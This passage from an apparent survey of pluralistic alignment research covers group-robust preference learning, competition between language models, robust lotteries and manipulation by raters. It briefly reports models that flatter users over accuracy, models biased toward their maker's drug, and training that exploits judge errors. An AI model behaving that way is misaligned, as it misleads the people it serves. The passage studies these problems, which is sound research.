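These experiments are small and favour GLHF in some ways. The researchers deliberately included groups that disagreed with the majority, and they had explored the coffee data before choosing those groups. They compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups, so the results don't show that it beats other methods that use group information. Choosing among four coffees is also far simpler than choosing among all the texts a model could write.

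The theory doesn't explain the good results either. For people aged 45 or over, who made up 14% of the sample, the formula gives a maximum margin of about 2.5 at 95% confidence, but no margin can exceed 1. Lowering the formula's maximum to 0.1 would take about 1.35 million comparisons for this one prompt.

### When each model chooses whom to serve

GLHF assumes a single developer who wants to serve every group. Companies with separate models may prefer to serve whichever groups bring them the most attention. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies this competition as a game between language models that run social media accounts. Each model chooses how much weight to give each group, and its posts are a mixture of what models trained on those groups would write.

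A model's payoff rises when it gives weight to large groups, and is reduced by one penalty for inconsistency between groups and another for resembling its competitors. Wang, Pan and colleagues prove that, apart from a few exceptional settings, there is at most one equilibrium in which every model gives every group some weight. In that equilibrium, all the models choose the same mixture.

Take two models and two groups, with 60% and 40% of the population. Let a be the reward for reaching an audience and d the penalty for resembling the other model. The inconsistency penalty is the same for every mixture of two groups, so it drops out. Each model is willing to mix when both groups are equally rewarding, which gives the smaller group a weight of

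w = 1/2 − a / (10d)

When the reward a equals the penalty for resemblance d, each model gives the smaller group 40% of its weight. That weight falls to 10% when a is four times d, and to zero when a is at least five times d.

To see how often this could happen, Wang, Pan and colleagues used models trained on groups defined by politics, region or personality trait. They trained the personality models themselves and took the others from earlier work. They then measured how much the models' answers differed and used their formula to calculate the equilibrium under many combinations of rewards and penalties. They counted a group as excluded when its weight fell below 5%.

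Exclusion was rare for most models but more common for those trained to reason step by step. Among the settings in the personality data that had an equilibrium with positive weights, the exclusion rate was 5.0% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and 1.1% for the ordinary version. These rates leave out the settings with no such equilibrium, which the published figures imply were about 55% of the total for the ordinary version and 10% for the reasoning version. The rates therefore don't establish which version excludes groups more often overall.

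In one example, a larger penalty for resembling other accounts removed most of the exclusion, so a platform might protect small groups by rewarding accounts that differ from the others. But the calculations only predict what models would do if they had these payoffs, and nobody ran the accounts to test the predictions.

The definition of inconsistency also affects the result. For each pair of groups, the penalty multiplies their disagreement by the square of their combined weight, and then it adds up the results. Suppose there are three groups and each pair disagrees by 1. A model that serves only one group gets a penalty of 2, while a model that serves all three equally gets 4/3. The penalty therefore discourages serving a group with unusual views, even if the model serves nobody else and never contradicts itself.

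Users may be better off in equilibria where models specialise. In the two-group example, whenever a is less than five times d, there is also an equilibrium in which one model serves only the larger group and the other only the smaller one. Everyone then has a model that serves them, even though each model gives one group no weight. The experiments don't cover equilibria of this kind.

### Competition between misaligned models

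A user may also do well when no single model shares their goals. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who consults models built by drug companies. Each model's goals are for the patient to recover and for the doctor to prescribe its own company's drug.

Suppose two companies each have a model, and each model's utility for a prescription is the health benefit, plus 0.2 if its company makes the drug. The average of the two utilities is then the health benefit plus 0.1, whichever company's drug the doctor prescribes. The models' biases cancel out because the added 0.1 is the same for every drug and doesn't affect the choice.

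More generally, the condition requires some weighted average of the models' utilities, plus a constant, to stay within ε of the user's utility for every action and state of the world. Each company first commits to how its model will behave. The user then picks the model that will help them most and acts on its output. Each company cares about the user's final action whether or not the user picks its model.

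Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user's expected utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would provide. The proof supposes that the user is doing worse than this:

- Any company could then win the user by making its model behave like the aligned one.
- In equilibrium no company gains by doing so, so each company likes the present outcome at least as much as the aligned outcome.
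- The weighted average of their utilities must therefore be at least as high for the present outcome. That average is within ε of the user's utility, up to the constant, so the present outcome can be at most 2ε worse for the user.

This contradicts the assumption. Nobody needs to know the weights, because they appear only in the proof. Two more results cover users who consult all the models, under extra assumptions about what they could learn from an aligned model.

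The condition fails when the models share a bias. Suppose there is also a cheap generic drug whose maker has no model. The average now favours both branded drugs over the generic by 0.1. The best choice of constant leaves ε at 0.05, so the guarantee allows the doctor to lose up to 0.1. Likewise, if every company wanted to keep users talking longer, adding more models with the same aim wouldn't help.

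To test the condition, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then repeated this with 100 rewordings of the instructions. They treated the original judgments as the user's utility and each reworded set as an imperfectly aligned model. The best weighted combination of these models had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single model's. For film ratings, where the target was the average human rating, the reduction was 75%. *Alignment via Competition*, the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports these two tests. The later version adds a test on opinion polls, in which combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than any one model did.

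These tests support the idea that combinations can be better aligned than their parts, but they measure average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error. Also, a 52% fall in squared error means the typical error shrank by only about 31%.

In small simulations of the game itself, with up to six models, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts. Adding a second model usually brought a significant gain. The simulated companies found their best strategies and the user interpreted every message correctly, conditions that would be hard to meet in a real market.

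The theory also assumes that all users have the same utility. Collina and colleagues suggest that one set of models might eventually serve people with different values, since each person could use the models in their own way. The present theorem would cover all of these people only if its condition held for each person's utility separately.

### Who defines the groups?

GLHF protects only the groups that developers name, and only on average. Women over 45 belong to two of the coffee groups, but a policy could serve them badly and still do well in both. Adding them to the list as a separate group would itself require little extra data, but the group's small size could require much more. People who don't disclose their age or gender get only the protection that covers everyone.

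A group label is also only a rough guide to what a person wants. The study of German and American raters described earlier found only modest agreement within demographic groups. A woman who likes the majority's favourite coffee may get it less often because other women prefer a different one. Developers could let people choose their own groups or set their preferences directly instead of inferring them.

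More detailed information about people doesn't guarantee that a model will treat them equally. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) adapts a model to each person's values. The method improved results across the whole range of values, but the model still followed values such as concern for others more readily than values such as personal success.

### The privacy cost

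These methods need personal information both during training and whenever someone uses the model. GLHF needs a list of the user's group memberships, which may include health, religion or politics if those groups are relevant, and value profiles reveal even more.

A model may also use information about a user when it is irrelevant. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models user profiles and records of past conversations, then asked questions whose answers didn't depend on the user. The models' score for avoiding irrelevant personal details worsened by 45.9% on average. The researchers had deliberately included past conversations on related topics to elicit this mistake, so it may be less common in ordinary use.

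*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) warns that assistants whose personality matches the user's can encourage people to share too much, and that personalised text is more persuasive. It recommends telling users when a model has personalised an answer and what data it used.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested such effects with 992 people who discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions with some people, knew others' answers to a survey, and had no personal information about the rest. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Five days is too short to show the effects of years of use.

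### Narrower answers, and answers people must share

A policy that learns a group's favourite may stop showing that group anything else. To measure this narrowing, Wang, Wu and colleagues asked models for advice on behalf of 50 invented people. They pooled the suggestions made to all 50, marked which ones would be useful to each person, and counted how many of those the personalised answers included. Personalisation worsened their measure of narrowing by 41.7% on average. It also worsened the models' tendency to agree with users' opinions at the expense of accuracy or balance, by 61.7%.

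Narrowing matters most when people use a model to understand public questions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns that people may lose the common knowledge that public debate needs. It proposes limits on personalisation and explicit requirements for diversity. In GLHF, a KL limit can preserve diversity if the reference policy is varied. In the coffee study, even a group that agreed completely on one coffee would have got others at least 27% of the time.

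Some answers should not depend on the group. If one group preferred a wrong explanation of why the sky is blue, GLHF would learn to give it to them. As with a maximal lottery, developers would have to remove false and dangerous responses first. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which studies how to adapt a model to each user's sensitivity to toxic language, similarly recommends keeping personalisation within broader safety limits.

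People who have to act together may also need the same answer. Two parents who ask how to manage their child's allergy should get the same plan, even if only one of them is over 45. Developers can vary the wording to suit each parent while keeping the instructions the same. They can choose those instructions by treating everyone as one group, as NLHF does.

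## English and Spanish speakers: when the population or its preferences are uncertain

When developers pool everyone's votes, the result depends on how many voters come from each group. The voters may not match the people who later use the model, and the mix can change over time. Khalaf and colleagues study this problem for lotteries that pick one of several AI models to answer.

### A two-point change in the population

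The example uses invented votes on three models. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. Every pairwise vote splits 80 to 20, a margin of 0.6.

Write α for the share of English speakers in the pooled population. Model 1 beats model 2 by 0.6 and model 2 beats model 3 by 0.6, whatever α is. The margin of model 1 over model 3 is

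0.6α − 0.6(1 − α) = 0.6(2α − 1)

With 51% English speakers, this margin is 0.012, so model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always picks it. With 49%, the margin is −0.012 and the majorities form a cycle. The formula for three-way cycles gives models 1 and 3 a probability of 49.5% each and model 2 a probability of 1%.

The pooled win rate hardly notices. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the margin a fixed lottery can guarantee changes by no more than the total change in the groups' weights, which is 0.04 here. The actual change is smaller still: with 49% English speakers, always picking model 1 wins 49.4% of comparisons against model 3. The groups themselves notice much more. The table shows the win rate of three lotteries against the strongest rival within each group:

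| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Always model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Maximal lottery with 49% English speakers | 35% | 35% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |

### Preparing for the worst mix

The robust lottery in the last row prepares for the worst mix of groups as well as the strongest rival. Write M(w) for the pooled margins when the groups have weights w. Khalaf and colleagues choose the lottery p that solves

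maximise over p: min over w, min over q of M(w)(p, q)

The weights w can be any mix that results from moving at most a share ρ (rho) of the population between groups. With ρ = 0, the solution is the ordinary maximal lottery. With ρ = 1, the mix could consist of a single group, so the lottery has to do well in every group. A linear program finds the solution.

We can solve the example with ρ = 1 by hand. Among English speakers, the strongest rival always picks model 1, and the lottery's margin against it is −0.6(1 − p₁). Among Spanish speakers, the lottery's margin against a rival that always picks model 3 is −0.6(p₁ − p₂), which is at most 0.6(1 − 2p₁) because p₂ cannot exceed 1 − p₁. The English margin equals this Spanish upper bound when p₁ = 2/3. The robust lottery therefore picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third of the time, for a margin of −0.2 and a win rate of 40%.

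Model 2 is included here because it beats model 3, the strongest rival among Spanish speakers, even though both groups prefer model 1 to model 2.

Preparing for the worst mix doesn't always prevent abrupt changes in the lottery. Suppose developers estimate that half the population speaks English and set ρ = 0.02 to allow for a true share anywhere from 48% to 52%. The robust lottery then picks model 1 with 98% probability and model 2 with 2%. If their estimate falls by one point, to 49%, the lottery becomes 49% model 1, 1% model 2 and 50% model 3. Its guaranteed win rate is 49.4% in both cases.

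### Real votes in four languages

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 votes that LMArena users cast on 23 models between April and July 2025. The site does not publish voters' personal details, so the researchers grouped the votes by prompt language: 26,172 in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese.

The ordinary lottery always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery with ρ = 1 chooses among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, larger values of ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served language and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. Robustness also reduced overfitting. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about six percentage points lower on the held-out votes than on the votes used to compute the lottery, and with ρ = 1 the gap was about two points. A second dataset, with voters grouped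 by ethnicity, gave similar results.

The evidence that language groups disagree about particular models is weaker. In the most contested pair, English prompts favoured Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash, while prompts in the other three languages favoured Gemini. This result is based on 54 English votes and 32 others, only five of them Chinese. The pair is also the most extreme of 253, so chance probably contributed to the difference.

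Developers still have to choose ρ. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula that covers sampling error in the group sizes. For four groups and 37,109 votes, it gives a ρ of about 0.024 at 95% confidence. The bigger worry is that people who vote on LMArena differ from people who use chatbots, and no formula based on the votes alone can measure that difference.

### When the equilibrium changes smoothly

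*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* cites smoothness as an advantage of the game, and this smoothness does hold for the paper's three types of people. All three margins are close to 1/3, so a small change in the population cannot reverse a majority.

The English and Spanish example differs because one margin is close to zero, and its sign determines whether model 1 beats every other model or belongs to a cycle. With a finite list of responses and no KL penalty, the equilibrium can jump only at a population that has more than one equilibrium. An even split between English and Spanish speakers is such a population, because any lottery over models 1 and 3 that picks model 1 at least half the time is then maximal.

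Koriyama and Liang prove that a KL penalty removes the jumps by making the equilibrium change continuously with the payoffs. In the example, with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks the three models equally often, reducing the share of English speakers from 51% to 49% lowers the probability of model 1 only from 61% to 59%. A weaker penalty makes the change steeper. A drawback is that the penalised equilibrium picks model 2 about 14% of the time, even though both groups prefer model 1 to it.

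### When the preferences themselves are uncertain

Khalaf and colleagues treat each group's preferences as known and only the mix of groups as uncertain. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also treats the preferences themselves as uncertain. Developers estimate preferences from limited and noisy comparisons, and the people who use a model may not want the same things as the people who rated it.

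When a vote is close, a small error in measuring it can greatly change the equilibrium. Suppose response 1 beats response 2 by 53 to 47, response 2 beats response 3 by 80 to 20, and response 3 beats response 1 by 80 to 20. Without a penalty, the equilibrium gives responses 1 and 2 about 48% of the time each, and response 3 about 5% of the time. If the true result of the close vote is 47 to 53, response 2 beats both others, so it is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium always gives it. Ahmed and colleagues call this "fragile consensus".

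In this game, the opponent chooses both a rival policy and the preferences that decide the comparisons, which must be close enough to the developers' estimate. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between the chosen and estimated shares for each pair, and the sum over all pairs must be at most ρ. Because the limit applies to the sum, the opponent can change one pair a lot or many pairs a little. A limit of 0.2 is generous, since it allows the opponent to turn one evenly split vote into roughly 80 to 20.

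The opponent now has an advantage, so the policy is no longer guaranteed to win half the time. Instead, the solution guarantees a minimum win rate for all preferences within the budget. Finding the worst case exactly is NP-hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues replace the strict budget with a penalty for exceeding it. This makes a game with four players: the policy, its rival, a player who chooses the preferences and a player who sets the penalty.

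The average of the policies in training provably approaches the solution of this substitute game. The general bound on the error from the substitution is weak, because it is at least ρ/(4τ), which equals 1 for ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, and no win rate can be off by more than 1. A further assumption removes this error. However, the theorems don't cover the variants of the algorithm used in the experiments.

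The clearest results come from 60 artificial prompts, each with three responses in a cycle like the one above. With a budget of 0.2, ordinary training ended about 0.032 below the best achievable worst-case payoff, while robust training ended 0.0014 below it. Robust training did better on all 60 prompts when the test budget matched the training budget. But a policy trained for a budget of 0.4 was too cautious for a test budget of 0.05, and did worse than the ordinary policy on every prompt.

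In a second experiment, three simulated groups of raters preferred detailed, concise and balanced continuations of film reviews, respectively. For every combination of budgets tested, the robust policy matched or beat the ordinary one under at least 77% of the sampled mixes of groups. This measure counts a tie as a win, so two identical policies would score 100%.

The third experiment trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. PairRM, a model that compares two texts directly, supplied the training preferences, and three other language models judged the results on 1,000 prompts. They preferred the robust model's summaries to the ordinary NLHF model's 58 to 73% of the time in five of the six comparisons, and 49% of the time in the sixth. Because the judges had no part in training, this is some evidence that the method works for preferences it wasn't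 trained on. No people judged the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains carry over to human disagreement.

### Errors in the preference model

Even ordinary NLHF tolerates small errors in the preference model. The learned equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival according to the model, so if every share the model predicts is within e of the truth, the policy's true win rate is at least 1/2 − e. However, e is the largest error over all pairs of responses. A model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about a few unusual responses, and training may exploit those errors.

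Shi and colleagues showed that correctly predicting which response the majority prefers in each pair is enough to preserve the Condorcet winner, but that the guarantee about the Smith set also requires the predictions for the two orders of a pair to add up to 1. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that they do, but AI judges often violate this assumption.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent judgments on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama3-8B. The bias can systematically favour one position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance.

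A preference for the first answer can reverse the outcome of the game. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, but the judge adds ten percentage points to whichever response comes first. Developers always put the trained policy's response first, and count identical responses as a tie. The policy's payoffs are then:

| | Rival gives A | Rival gives B |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy gives A** | 50% | 65% |
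| **Policy gives B** | 55% | 50% |

The policy with the best guarantee gives A only 25% of the time and wins 53.75% against either response. It mostly gives the response that a majority rejects because the bonus rewards it for differing from its rival.

Developers can fix this by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and averaging the results. A gets 65% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, so the average is the correct 55%. This doubles the number of judgments and doesn't remove other biases, such as favouring long answers.

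Averaging also cannot recover a preference that the judge doesn't have. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts matched reference answers on 60 to 69% of pairs where the order made no difference, but on only 47 to 51% of pairs where it did, which is about chance. Averaging the two orders turns these pairs into ties, and the equilibrium is least stable near ties. In the same study, a judge's internal activations predicted which verdicts would flip, so developers might reserve the second query for doubtful pairs. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the order effect separately and uses a limited number of human comparisons to calibrate several judges.

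### When raters try to steer the model

Raters can also give false answers on purpose. If they care how the model behaves and know that their answers influence it, they are playing a separate game, in which each chooses what to report.

Voters can manipulate rules based on majorities by lying, because a false report can create or break a cycle. In the earlier example, Ana's group could use this to get its second choice every time by claiming to prefer blue to red. When there are three or more responses, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a rule without randomness can be strategyproof, meaning that nobody ever gains by lying, only if it always follows the same voter or always chooses between the same two responses.

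Lanctot and colleagues note that maximal lotteries avoid some of the manipulation that affects deterministic rules. But Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that proportional sampling is the only strategyproof lottery rule that treats voters equally and allows any option to win outright. It picks a randomly chosen person's favourite, so it isn't Condorcet-consistent.

Gibbard's result counts a lie as a gain if it raises the voter's expected utility for some utilities that fit their ranking. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) count a lie as a gain only if the voter is more likely to prefer a draw from the new lottery to a draw from the honest one than the reverse. The lie by Ana's group fails this test, because the honest lottery gives red, which the group prefers to blue, 50% of the time and green, which it likes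 less than blue, only 30%. Even under this stricter test, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong prove that with four or more options, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is strategyproof, and this includes the equilibrium of NLHF without a KL penalty. With three options, at least one such rule is strategyproof.

Methods that average people's input have a different weakness, which is that they encourage exaggeration. In *The Battling Influencers Game*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues study data providers who each want to pull a model towards their own position. Suppose two providers report positions on a scale from 0 to 6, and the model adopts the average. One wants the model at 1 and the other at 4. If both are honest, the model ends up at 2.5. But the second provider gains by reporting more than 4, and the first responds by reporting less than 1. This continues until they report 0 and 6, which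 puts the model at 3.

If the providers want 1 and 2 instead, the first reports 0 and the second reports 4. The model ends up at 2, the second provider's target. Wu, Zhu and colleagues prove that when all the targets differ, all providers but at most one exaggerate to the limit in any equilibrium without mixed strategies. If one provider doesn't, the model ends up at that provider's target.

### The price of honesty

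Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k raters whose rewards are weighted sums of a response's features. They show that a single dishonest rater can make the policy from one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. Preventing such manipulation completely can also make the policy much worse.

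They also prove that any strategyproof method for k raters can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof treats the method as a voting rule and applies the theorem about rules that follow one fixed voter or choose between a fixed pair of options. If the method follows one rater, the other nine may want something else. If it always chooses between the same two responses, both may be worthless to everyone.

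These are worst cases, and a median does much better when preferences have more structure. Suppose three raters want a model at 1, 2 and 5 on the scale from 0 to 6. The median is 2, and the third rater cannot move it by reporting 6 instead of 5. If people's preferences are single-peaked along a line, the median favourite is also the Condorcet winner, so majority rule gives the same protection against misreporting, as long as the reported preferences must also be single-peaked along that line.

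Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's weights separately, take the median weight for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on this gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The chosen policy approaches the best one as the number of raters grows, provided the number of comparisons per rater also grows fast enough.

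The method assumes that a policy can set each feature independently. That is doubtful for text, since an answer can't easily be both very short and very thorough. The method also requires data on which rater made each comparison, while NLHF uses only the pooled vote.
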